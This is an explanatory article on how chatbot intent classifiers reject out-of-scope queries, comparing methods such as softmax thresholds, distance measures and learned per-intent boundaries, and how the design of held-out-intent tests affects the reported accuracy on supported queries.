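# Out-of-scope rejection in intent classifiers: what refusing unfamiliar queries costs on the queries a chatbot does support

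## What an intent classifier does and why it must refuse some queries

An intent classifier is the part of a chatbot that identifies what a user is asking for. It assigns a message to one of a fixed list of requests that the chatbot supports, called intents. In a banking app, reporting a lost card might be one intent and checking a balance another. A message that belongs to one of the intents is an in-scope query, and a message that belongs to none of them is an out-of-scope query (many papers write "out-of-domain"). The classifier should sort in-scope queries into the right intents and refuse out-of-scope ones, but any rule for refusing unfamiliar messages risks refusing some that the chatbot could have handled.

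### Building a task chatbot

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues wrote in *Using Meta-Knowledge Mined from Identifiers to Improve Intent Recognition in Conversational Systems* (2021) that most deployed chatbots followed a design they call the intent-action paradigm. Developers define each intent by a set of example messages. The software matches each user message to an intent or marks it as out-of-scope, and the chatbot carries out the corresponding action.

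Commercial platforms let developers set this up by filling in a form. Google Cloud's *Intents* lists four parts of a basic intent in Dialogflow, Google's tool for building chatbots: training phrases (the example messages), an action, parameters to extract from the message, such as a date or a place, and the responses to send back. The developer of a weather bot would write a few ways of asking for the forecast and rely on machine learning to recognize others.

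Intent classifiers often have only a few training examples per intent. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers trained on only 10 or 30 examples per intent because commercial projects typically start with little data. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) used 100 per intent, as an amount a team on a limited budget could gather.

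Bank of America's assistant Erica uses this design at a large scale, with nearly 700 million interactions in 2025, or close to two million a day (Bank of America, 2026). According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Erica maps short customer messages to more than 700 intents. For example, a request to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch triggers a payment intent. The software then finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and the memo line, and shows the result for confirmation. The bank chose not to use large language models, partly because of cost and partly because its technology chief would not accept being wrong 2% of the time. The accuracy figures below suggest that this standard is hard for an intent classifier to meet too.

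### From a message to an intent

Casanueva and colleagues also released BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 customer-service queries covering 77 banking intents. One query reads "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" A top-up adds money to an account, and the right intent is failed top-up. Their classifiers handle such a message in a few steps.

An intent classifier first passes the query through a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers called a sentence embedding. The encoder has already learned from a large amount of text, so sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. For example, a message saying that a deposit failed should get an embedding similar to that of one saying that a top-up would not go through. Casanueva and colleagues used two ready-made encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and ConveRT, without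 changing them.

A second, much smaller network takes the embedding and computes one raw score for each of the 77 intents. This small network is the only part that learns from the bank's own examples. Its scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score of intent $i$ and there are $K$ intents, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

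The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the $K$ values add up to one. The chatbot picks the intent with the highest probability and runs its action. That probability is also the most commonly used confidence score, the number a classifier attaches to its best guess.

Each training message has a one-hot label, which is a list with a 1 in the position of the correct intent and a 0 everywhere else. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of [1, 0, 0] for a message that belongs to the first of three intents. Training adjusts the small network until its probabilities come close to these labels. Every label assigns its message wholly to one intent, so no label is all zeros.

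The method works well when every query belongs to a supported intent, as in the BANKING77 test set, which covers 77 intents. Using both encoders together, Casanueva and colleagues reached 85.19% accuracy on that set with 10 training examples per intent, and 93.36% with the full training set.

### Why an ordinary classifier cannot decline

Suppose a bank's chatbot supports three intents: failed top-up, reverted top-up and lost card. One customer asks why a top-up failed. Another asks about a mortgage, which the bot does not support. The scores below are invented, but any softmax classifier uses the same arithmetic.

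| Intent | Raw score, top-up question | Raw score, mortgage question | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed top-up | 4 | 1 | 84.4% |
| Reverted top-up | 2 | −1 | 11.4% |
| Lost card | 1 | −2 | 4.2% |

The mortgage question scores three points lower on every intent, so it is a worse match for all of them, but the probabilities are the same. Subtracting 3 from every score multiplies each exponential by the same factor, and the division cancels it. The 84.4% measures how far the best intent leads the other two, not how well any of them fits, so the chatbot answers the mortgage question with an explanation of failed top-ups.

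An ordinary classifier picks the intent with the highest probability, even when all the intents score about the same. With 77 intents, that probability can be as low as 1/77, about 1.3%, and the classifier will still act on it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) makes this point about image classifiers, which always have a most likely class and so must assign a picture of something new to one of the classes they have. In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a picture of rocks as a baseball.

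One fix is to act only when the confidence score is high enough. This helps because unfamiliar inputs often produce flatter scores than the mortgage question did in the invented example. But Bendale and Boult found it fairly weak for images, because only a small fraction of their unknown inputs received low probabilities for every class. Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, show the failure in a toy problem. They trained a network on points arranged in spirals, then gave it a point far from all of them. Softmax still returned a high probability for one of the spirals.

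Another solution is to add a "none of these" intent with its own training examples. Bendale and Boult accept that developers can do this for unsupported inputs they have thought of, but argue that nobody can collect examples of everything else.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, split 150 intents into two halves, as if they belonged to two different apps, and trained a classifier on only one half. The classifier, built on the language encoder RoBERTa, scored 96.8% on the app it was trained for and 0% on the other. It could not have scored higher on the second app because none of that app's 75 intents were among its possible outputs.

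### The closed world and the open one

Researchers call the underlying premise the closed-world assumption, which is that the training data includes every class there is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which classifies every picture as one or the other. Under the open-world assumption, other classes exist and will appear in use, so the model has to both sort the known classes and recognise when an input belongs to none of them. The textbook describes this as considerably harder, partly because there is no limit to the number of unknown classes.

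Chatbots operate in an open world, as does almost any practical use of intent classification, according to Pinhanez and Cavalin (2022) in *Exploring the Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes*. Many text classifiers still assume a closed world, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026).

Chatbot users see an empty text box but not the list of intents the chatbot supports, which is why Larson and colleagues call out-of-scope queries inevitable. The ones they collected are sensible things to ask an assistant, such as "how are my sports teams doing" or "create a contact labeled mom". These queries are out of scope only because the developers didn't build those functions, and nothing in the wording shows this.

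*Transparent Conversational Agents* (2025) gives little reason to expect that telling people what a chatbot can do will eliminate out-of-scope queries, especially from first-time users. In its experiment, 56 people each held three spoken conversations with an agent, which described its capabilities along the way to some of them. Those people spoke in longer sentences, but their understanding of what the agent could do was not significantly different from that of the other group. Both groups improved with practice. The study was small, and a clear list of functions on a screen might work better than speech.

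### Two mistakes

Once a chatbot can refuse, it can go wrong in two new senses of the word: it can fail to refuse when it should, and it can refuse when it should not. (It can also send a supported query to the wrong supported intent, but that error was there before anyone thought of refusing.)

A customer writes "cancel the transfer I sent this morning" to a bank bot that can make transfers but cannot cancel them. Because the message looks a lot like a transfer request, the classifier accepts it as one, and the bot starts setting up a second payment. This error, called a false acceptance, may only produce an irrelevant reply that the customer notices, but at worst the bot does something the customer did not ask for, which is why a confirmation screen like Erica's is worth having.

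The opposite mistake is a false rejection, where the bot declines a query it supports. Another message from BANKING77 reads, "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" The correct intent is linking an existing card, but because the message contains the words "lost card", a classifier might well divide its probability between that intent and the one for lost cards. If its best score then falls short of the required level, the bot declines to answer, although it has the right answer ready. From the confidence score alone, a supported query that is hard to classify can look just like an unfamiliar one.

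Larson and colleagues treat false acceptance as worse than false rejection. They reason that a user whose unsupported request is accepted gets a completely wrong response, while a user whose request is refused gets a fallback message that prompts another try or explains what the chatbot covers. They therefore measured the share of out-of-scope queries each classifier caught, alongside its accuracy on the supported intents.

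That argument depends on how useful the fallback message is. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reviewed complaints from bank customers. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same unhelpful replies and offers no route to a human. This often happens when the problem is beyond the chatbot's capabilities, but customers with everyday requests get stuck too. One customer with a credit card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee as a result. Paying a bill is a standard chatbot function, so the software may have failed to recognise a supported request, though the complaint alone isn't enough to tell. A refusal does little harm when a second attempt works or a person takes over. Erica, for instance, suggests related topics or a human associate when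 none of its listed questions fits.

The number of queries also matters. American Banker reports that customers start by typing a question roughly 40% of the time. If that share holds across two million interactions a day, a classifier that wrongly refused 1% of typed questions would turn away about 8,000 of them daily. Larson and colleagues' ranking of the two mistakes is reasonable for a single message, but a developer cannot use it alone to decide how many false rejections are worth accepting to prevent one false acceptance.

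### The cost of refusing, in two parts

Making a chatbot better at refusing unsupported queries can make it worse at handling supported ones, and how much worse depends on what the developers change.

Developers can keep the classifier and change the threshold, the confidence score below which the chatbot rejects a query. Dialogflow has such a setting on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, and Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains that a fallback intent takes over when no intent reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the chatbot will reject at least as many out-of-scope queries as before, and at least as many in-scope ones. Experiments are needed only to measure how many more in-scope queries it rejects for each additional out-of-scope query it rejects.

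Or they may change the classifier itself, by training it differently, replacing its one-hot labels or using another model. The new classifier might get better at both rejecting out-of-scope queries and sorting supported ones, or it might get better at one and worse at the other.

A drawing in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between moving a threshold and changing the classifier. The messages of one intent form a long, narrow cloud of points, with unsupported messages scattered around it. If the boundary is a ball, making it small enough to keep the unsupported messages out also cuts off both ends of the cloud. Resizing the ball is like moving a threshold, because accepting more supported messages also means accepting more unsupported ones. Using an ellipsoid instead changes the classifier. An ellipsoid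 can follow the shape of the cloud, so it accepts most of the supported messages and still excludes most of the others, with almost no trade-off, at least in the drawing.

Pinhanez and colleagues tested chatbots from 200 professional projects and found that replacing the one-hot labels reduced false acceptances in two thirds of them, but improved accuracy at sorting in-scope queries in only about 16%. Rodrigues and Vas compared their trained RoBERTa classifier with Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model that was given the list of intents but no training examples. Claude Haiku caught 85.6% of out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, but it classified fewer in-scope queries correctly, 89.2% compared with RoBERTa's 96.0%.

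A new method may accept fewer out-of-scope queries than an old one without being a better classifier, because a stricter threshold makes it refuse more queries of every kind. To rule this out, researchers must set both classifiers' thresholds so that they wrongly refuse the same share of in-scope queries, then count how many out-of-scope queries each accepts.

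## How a classifier decides to reject a query

Under most rejection rules, the software computes a number that rises as a query looks less familiar, and rejects the query when that number reaches a limit. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a formula. The rules differ in how they compute the number, what data a developer has to collect first, and which supported queries they refuse by mistake.

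### A threshold on the highest probability

The simplest rule reuses the softmax probabilities that an intent classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for neural networks in general. If $p_i$ is the probability of intent $i$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the chatbot rejects a query when

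$$\max_i p_i < \theta$$

and otherwise acts on the most probable intent. Developers can add this rule to a finished classifier without retraining it, although they usually need some out-of-scope queries to choose $\theta$.

Suppose an assistant has three intents: changing the user's name, changing the assistant's name, and controlling smart home devices. The table lists invented raw scores for four queries, followed by the resulting probabilities. The sports question comes from Larson and colleagues, and the other three queries appear in *Revisit Overconfidence for OOD Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022). The threshold is 70%.

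| Query | Supported? | Raw scores | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please lock the doors" | Yes | 0, 0.5, 5 | 0.7%, 1.1%, 98.2% | Accepted |
| "how are my sports teams doing" | No | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | 41.2%, 25.0%, 33.8% | Rejected |
| "can you call me a different name" | Yes | 3, 2.5, 0 | 60.4%, 36.6%, 3.0% | Wrongly rejected |
| "please clean the car windows" | No | 0, 0.5, 3 | 4.4%, 7.3%, 88.3% | Wrongly accepted |

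No single threshold gets the last two queries right, because any value low enough to accept the name request also accepts the one about the car windows. Wu and colleagues trace the two mistakes to different causes. The name request fits several similar intents, so the classifier divides the probability among them. The car window request has the same sentence structure as supported commands such as "please lock the doors".

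Hendrycks and Gimpel say unfamiliar inputs can score high because softmax uses an exponential, which turns a small lead in raw score into a large lead in probability. In the car windows example, a lead of 2.5 points makes the smart home intent about 12 times as probable as its nearest rival. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. They concluded that the probability is a misleading measure of certainty. But unfamiliar inputs still tended to score lower than correctly classified ones, and a threshold needs only that difference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the rule as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

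The rule uses only the top probability, but Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) argue in *D2U* that the others are useful too. Because a query that confuses the classifier tends to produce a flatter output, they measure how far the probabilities lie from a uniform set, in which every intent has the same share. The name request has a straight-line distance of 0.41 from uniform. A query with the same top probability but the rest split evenly, at 19.8% each, has a distance of only 0.33. A limit between the two would accept the name request and reject the other query, but it would still wrongly accept the car windows query, which has a distance of 0.67.

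One of the comparison methods in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) is DOC (Deep Open Classification), which replaces softmax with a sigmoid for each intent. A sigmoid turns one raw score into a probability independently of the other scores, so every intent can have a low probability at once. In the earlier example of a bank's chatbot, softmax gave a top-up question and an unsupported mortgage question the same 84.4%. Their highest raw scores were 4 and 1, which a sigmoid turns into 98.2% and 73.1%, so a threshold of 90% would accept the top-up question and reject the mortgage question.

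A single threshold also causes more false rejections for some intents than for others. Two intents about names will often split the probability between them, so users who want to change a name will be wrongly rejected more often than users who want to lock a door. Intents with few or very varied examples probably also have more false rejections. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, suggest that classifiers trained on less data give lower scores, but they reduced the data for all intents together, so the effect on one small intent is an inference.

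Wu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each intent. They run labelled validation queries through the classifier, group them by the intent that scores highest, and choose the threshold that best separates supported from unsupported queries in each group. In the example above, thresholds of 90% for the smart home intent and 50% for the two name intents would get all four queries right. An intent that often scores highest on unsupported queries gets a high threshold, so the classifier also rejects some of that intent's own less typical queries.

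The method also needs enough out-of-scope queries to cover every intent. Larson and colleagues' dataset, CLINC150, has 150 intents but only 100 out-of-scope queries for validation, so at least 50 intents will have none assigned to them. For those intents, Wu and colleagues use the common threshold.

### Learning from examples of what to refuse

A classifier can also learn from examples to reject queries. Larson and colleagues added the "none of these" intent mentioned earlier to their 150 intents, with out-of-scope queries as its training examples. Softmax then divides the probability among 151 classes, and the chatbot rejects a query when the extra class scores highest, so there is no threshold to choose.

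The extra class competes with the real intents for probability. Suppose its raw score is 3.2 for "can you call me a different name". It then gets 42.4% of the probability and the correct intent gets 34.7%, so the chatbot refuses the request even though the correct intent scores higher than every other supported intent. In *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, Xu, He and colleagues (2020) found that more out-of-scope training examples made the extra class better at catching unsupported queries but hurt performance on the supported intents. They also point out that unsupported queries have no meaning in common, which makes them odd to train as one class, and that developers must retrain the classifier whenever they add new out-of-scope examples.

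Yilmaz and Toraman use out-of-scope examples without creating a class for them. They train the network to give those examples equal probabilities for all supported intents, and leave the training objective for supported queries unchanged. A supported query therefore can't be assigned to an out-of-scope class by mistake, but if it resembles the out-of-scope examples, it may still get more even probabilities and fall below the limit.

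Another option is to put a filter in front of the intent classifier. In Larson and colleagues' version, the filter is a classifier that decides only whether a query is in scope, and the intent classifier sorts the queries that pass into the 150 intents. The intent classifier never receives the queries that the filter rejects, so it cannot correct a false rejection. If the filter passes 95% of supported queries and the intent classifier sorts 96% of those correctly, the chatbot handles 91.2% of supported queries correctly. The intent classifier has to assign every query it receives to some intent, so it misclassifies any unsupported query that gets through the filter.

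The filter needs a reasonable balance of in-scope and out-of-scope training examples, but Larson and colleagues had 15,000 in-scope queries and at most 250 out-of-scope ones. They tried cutting the in-scope queries to 1,000, which left fewer than seven examples of each intent. They also tried adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope group. But these sentences look little like requests to a chatbot, so a filter could learn to tell the two styles apart without learning much about which requests the chatbot supports.

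*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) keeps the two stages but uses a one-class classifier for the first. This classifier learns the boundary of a single group, here the supported queries, and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. This avoids the problem of balance, but a supported query wrongly refused at the first stage still never reaches the second.

Good out-of-scope examples take a lot of work to collect. Larson and colleagues took some from crowd workers' mistakes, which were queries written for one intent that fit none. For the rest, they wrote prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and kept at most four queries per prompt so that no topic would dominate. Only about 69% of the queries from prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics were actually out of scope. People who knew all 150 intents had to find the in-scope ones, because a supported query labelled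 as out-of-scope trains the classifier to reject queries it should accept. Some errors remained after the checking. Podolskiy and colleagues found "give me the weather forecast for today" labelled as out-of-scope in a dataset that has a weather intent.

Bendale and Boult pointed out that even careful collection cannot cover every kind of unsupported query. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* that a classifier trained on an arbitrary selection of these queries may fail on other kinds. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) trains the extra class on constructed examples. This saves the labour of collecting queries, but the classifier's performance then depends on how well the constructed examples resemble real unsupported queries.

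### Distance from the centre of an intent

Developers can avoid out-of-scope training examples by measuring how far a query lies from the supported ones. The average of the embeddings of an intent's training messages gives its centre. For a new query with embedding $x$, the software measures the distance to every centre $\mu_c$ and keeps the smallest. If that distance exceeds a limit, the chatbot rejects the query. With the familiar Euclidean distance, squared for convenience, the score is

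$$d_E(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top (x-\mu_c)$$

Unlike a softmax probability, this score measures how far the query is from the nearest intent's centre. A query far from every centre has a high score even if one centre is much closer than the others.

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although supported queries may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

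$$d_M(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies around the intents' centres and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks distances in directions where supported queries vary widely and stretches distances in directions where they vary little.

In a two-dimensional example, embeddings have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. A supported query lies 4 units to the right of its centre, and an unsupported query lies 3 units above that centre. Their squared Euclidean distances are 16 and 9, so any limit that rejects the unsupported query also rejects the supported one. Dividing each squared distance by the variance in its direction gives Mahalanobis scores of 16/9 (about 1.8) and 9, so a limit of 5 rejects only the unsupported query.

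Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the method's success to encoders fine-tuned on the chatbot's own intents. Such an encoder groups supported queries into dense clusters, which makes distance useful for identifying unfamiliar ones. However, the usual version computes a single $\Sigma$ from all the intents. If people phrase one intent in unusually varied ways, the shared $\Sigma$ underestimates its spread, and its outlying queries look more unfamiliar than they are.

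The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate from few examples, as *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) explains. The paper's encoder produced embeddings of 768 numbers, so $\Sigma$ has 295,296 distinct entries. One experiment had five examples for each of 12 intents, or 60 messages, which can vary in at most 59 independent directions. The estimated matrix therefore shows no variation in the other 709 and has no inverse, so the software has to use an approximation.

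To check that this was the problem, Talur and colleagues kept the encoder trained on five examples per intent but estimated the covariance from more and more messages. Rejection improved sharply up to about 400 messages and only modestly after that. The embeddings had been good enough all along. A new chatbot has no such supply of extra messages, so they recommend shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

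$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar{v}\,I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{v}$ is the average variance across all directions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value they used, every direction gets at least a tenth of the average variance. This makes the matrix invertible and prevents a small departure from the centre in a low-variance direction from counting as a very large distance.

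Rejection also gets harder as a chatbot gains intents. When Talur and colleagues went from 3 intents to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest centre fell by 20%, and with all 150 intents the distance between supported and unsupported queries was down by 37%. A distance limit chosen for a small chatbot will therefore let in more unsupported queries as the chatbot grows. If developers tighten the limit, the chatbot will turn away supported queries at the edges of every intent.

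One method in *BED* (Owen, Ahmed and Kumar, 2023) compares a query with each training message instead of with the centre of each intent. The chatbot accepts the query if it is similar enough to any one of those messages. This suits an intent with several distinct phrasings, because its centre may lie in a gap between them. But one mislabelled training message is enough to make the chatbot accept every query close to it.

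Measuring distance doesn't help much when the encoder places a supported and an unsupported request in almost the same spot. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that their classifier accepted the unsupported request "read my friend's text message".

### Local density

An intent's messages may lie close together or far apart, so a distance that is normal for one intent can be unusual for another. Lin and Xu therefore use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of messages around a query with the density around its neighbours.

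The method finds the $k$ training messages nearest to a query $A$, a set written $N_k(A)$. For each neighbour $B$ it computes a reachability distance, which is the distance from $A$ to $B$ or the distance from $B$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The second quantity keeps the result from depending on tiny gaps between messages that are almost identical. The local density of $A$, written $\text{lrd}(A)$, is one divided by the average reachability distance to its neighbours. The final score is the average density of the neighbours divided by that of the query:

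$$\text{LOF}(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \frac{\text{lrd}(B)}{\text{lrd}(A)}$$

A score near 1 means that the query's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 marks it as an outlier. Suppose a query's average reachability distance is 2. If each neighbour's average is 0.5, their density is 1/0.5 = 2 and the query's is 1/2 = 0.5, so the score is 2/0.5 = 4. If the neighbours belong to an intent whose examples are more spread out, and their averages are also 2, the score is 1 and the chatbot accepts the query.

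This helps avoid rejecting queries for intents with varied wording, but it makes rejection more likely for unusual wording when an intent's training messages are nearly all alike. If nearly every training message for a lost card is "I lost my card", a message that describes the same problem differently may fall just outside a very dense cluster and get a high score. The method also needs enough messages to estimate density, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why it gets much worse when labelled data is scarce.

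Lin and Xu also changed the classifier that produces the embeddings. Ordinary softmax training rewards correct classification but does not require an intent's messages to lie close together. Their margin loss subtracts 0.35 from a message's similarity to its own intent during training, so the network has to bring the message closer to that intent to compensate. This produces tighter clusters with more space between them, which makes unsupported queries easier to spot. The method worked less well on a dataset of airline requests, whose intents include both flights and flight numbers. Lin and Xu think known and unknown requests in a single domain overlap too much in meaning for any of the methods they tested to do well.

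### A boundary for each intent

Zhang and colleagues learn a separate boundary for each intent from the supported queries alone, a method they call an adaptive decision boundary. They train an ordinary classifier, compute the centre $c_k$ of each intent $k$, and then learn the radius $\Delta_k$ of a ball around that centre. The chatbot rejects a query that lies outside every ball. Otherwise it chooses the intent with the nearest centre.

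Resizing a ball involves the trade-off described earlier, so training has to find a compromise. For an intent with $n_k$ training messages whose embeddings are $z_i$, the quantity it minimises amounts to

$$L_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \Big|\,\lVert z_i - c_k\rVert - \Delta_k\,\Big|$$

Each message outside the ball increases the radius by the same amount as each message inside decreases it. The radius starts small and grows until as many messages lie inside the ball as outside, which puts it at the median distance. If five messages lie 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units from the centre, the radius settles at 3. The message at 10 has no more influence than the one at 4.

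By this formula, about half of an intent's training messages would fall outside its ball. Zhang and colleagues write that the learned boundaries surround most of these messages, and their classifiers accept most supported queries, so the formula cannot fully explain the boundaries they obtained. It still shows a risk of rejecting supported messages, because nothing in the loss favours keeping them inside the ball over leaving them out. Those with the least typical wording fall outside first.

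A scattered intent gets a wider ball than a compact one, an adjustment that isn't possible with a single threshold. But the trade-off remains. When Zhang and colleagues made all the balls smaller or larger at test time, the classifier did worse than with the learned sizes.

*Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary* (2023) criticizes earlier work for setting each intent's radius from that intent's own messages alone. Its method also uses messages from other intents, expanding the ball when they are far away and shrinking it when they are near. An intent with close neighbours therefore gets less room for unusual wording.

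The ellipsoids of Zou and colleagues allow a different reach in each direction. A query lies inside the boundary of intent $k$ if

$$\lVert A_k(x-c_k)\rVert \le \Delta_k$$

where $A_k$ is a learned matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. This resembles Mahalanobis distance with a separate matrix for every intent. Here $\Delta_k$ is fixed at the average distance of the intent's messages from their centre, and training adjusts only the matrix. Supported messages affect the boundary only when they fall outside it, and then they push it outwards, so the messages already inside no longer pull it in.

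Artificial out-of-scope points pull the boundary inward. Zou and colleagues make these points by mixing the embeddings of messages from different intents. They usually give one message most of the weight, which places the point near a real intent. Unusual supported queries may lie in the same area, so a boundary that contracts to keep the artificial points out can exclude those queries too.

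## How unfamiliar queries are made for a test

To test a rejection rule, researchers need queries that the chatbot does not support. They can hide some supported intents from the classifier during training and test it on queries with those intents, or collect new queries from people. The choice affects how hard the queries are to reject, and so how much accuracy on supported queries the classifier seems to lose by rejecting them.

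### Holding out intents

Many datasets for intent classification, BANKING77 among them, contain no out-of-scope queries at all. Researchers get around this by holding out intents:

1. Choose some of the intents at random.
2. Remove their examples from the training data.
3. Train the classifier on the intents that remain.
4. Relabel the test messages of the removed intents as out-of-scope.
5. Run the classifier on the whole test set and record its errors.
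6. Repeat with a new random choice of intents, and average the results.

Pinhanez and colleagues made unfamiliar queries by removing intents from CLINC150, which has 150 supported queries for each of its 150 intents. They used 120 queries per intent for training and 30 for testing, or 18,000 and 4,500 in all. Removing 30 intents left 14,400 training queries. They kept all 4,500 test queries, but counted the 900 from removed intents as out-of-scope and the other 3,600 as in-scope. They drew five such sets of 30 intents.

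A query like "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is therefore in-scope in the draws that keep the text message intent and out-of-scope in the others.

The same team also tested a telecom company's customer service bot, which had 87 intents and only 1,024 test messages. In each draw they removed five intents, which would make about 60 messages out-of-scope if the intents were all the same size. They made 20 draws because the dataset was so small.

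Cavalin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Out-of-Scope Detection in Intent Classification*, removed 85 of the 285 intents from a Brazilian bank's chatbot in each of five draws. About 35% of the test messages were then out-of-scope. One intent had 1,189 examples, while some had two. The training data left after a draw ranged from 3,383 to 4,796 messages, probably in part because some draws removed the largest intent and others kept it.

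| Chatbot | Intents removed | Share of intents removed | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 30 of 150 | 20% | 5 |
| Telecom | 5 of 87 | 6% | 20 |
| Brazilian bank | 85 of 285 | 30% | 5 |

### How many intents to keep

Most papers keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents, hold out the rest, and report an average over ten runs for each setting. Lin and Xu took this convention from earlier work on text classification, and *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) still used it six years later. With 25% of CLINC150's intents kept, *DROID*'s test set had 1,140 in-scope queries from 38 intents, 3,360 queries from held-out intents, and the 1,200 out-of-scope queries that come with the dataset, so 80% of the test was out-of-scope.

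Changing the share of intents kept changes several things at once. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the adaptive decision boundary, measured their method on CLINC150 with F1, a score that combines the share of out-of-scope queries rejected, $r$, with the share of rejections that were right, $p$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

When the share of intents kept as supported rose from 25% to 75%, F1 for out-of-scope queries fell from 91.8% to 83.9%, and F1 for the supported intents rose from 76.8% to 88.6%.

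Much of this comes from the mix of queries in the test. A classifier that rejects everything has $r = 1$, and its $p$ is the out-of-scope share of the test. With 25% of the intents kept, that share is 80%, so rejecting everything gets an F1 of 88.9%, about three points below the real classifier's. With 75% kept, about 41% of the test is out-of-scope, and rejecting everything gets an F1 of about 58%.

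The mix also explains why the score for supported intents goes up. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 10% of out-of-scope queries. With 38 intents kept, it accepts 456 of them, an average of 12 for each supported intent, on top of the 30 queries that belong to that intent. With 112 kept, it accepts 234, or about two for each intent. The supported intents score higher in the second case, although the classifier rejects the same share of out-of-scope queries.

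Held-out queries also get harder to reject as more intents are kept, because the chatbot then supports more intents from the same domain, whose queries they may resemble. CLINC150 has ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, with 15 intents each. If 120 of the 150 intents are kept at random, a held-out intent has on average about 11 of the 14 other intents in its domain still in the chatbot. If 38 are kept, it has between three and four on average.

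Supported queries are easier to classify when fewer intents are kept, because there are fewer wrong intents to choose from. A classifier for 38 intents may never have to tell apart two intents that the full chatbot would often confuse. A hold-out test therefore tends to overstate the in-scope accuracy of the classifier a developer would deploy, especially when most intents are held out.

These effects are hard to separate in published results. On ATIS, the airline dataset mentioned earlier, Lin and Xu's F1 for unknown intents fell from 69.6% at the 25% setting to 39.6% at the 75% setting. Overlap in meaning may be part of the reason, as they suggest. But about 71% of the ATIS test set is flight requests, according to Rodrigues and Vas, and Lin and Xu's random choice favoured keeping large intents. In most draws, the out-of-scope queries must therefore have come from a few rare intents. Keeping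 more intents would also have left fewer out-of-scope queries, which lowers F1 by itself. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020) used the same kind of weighted choice, and its scores also fell between the two settings on all three of its datasets.

The number of intents seems to affect language models too. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that every large model it tested detected out-of-scope messages better when given a shorter list of intents.

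### Collecting queries from people

CLINC150 was built so that testers would not have to hold out intents. Of its 23,700 queries, 22,500 belong to the 150 intents and 1,200 are out of scope. Larson and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the out-of-scope queries for testing, 100 for training, and 100 for validation, the stage when developers choose settings such as the threshold.

Larson and colleagues collected the supported queries through the same kinds of crowdsourcing task as the out-of-scope ones, so that a classifier could not tell the two apart by style. They kept each worker's supported queries together in the training, validation or test set, because one person's queries tend to resemble each other. They divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt, so a classifier trained on some of them is still tested on queries written for new prompts. Rodrigues and Vas were still using the 1,000 test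 queries in 2026.

These are still requests that people invented for a small payment. The test sets in *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) instead contain real requests, taken from the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days.

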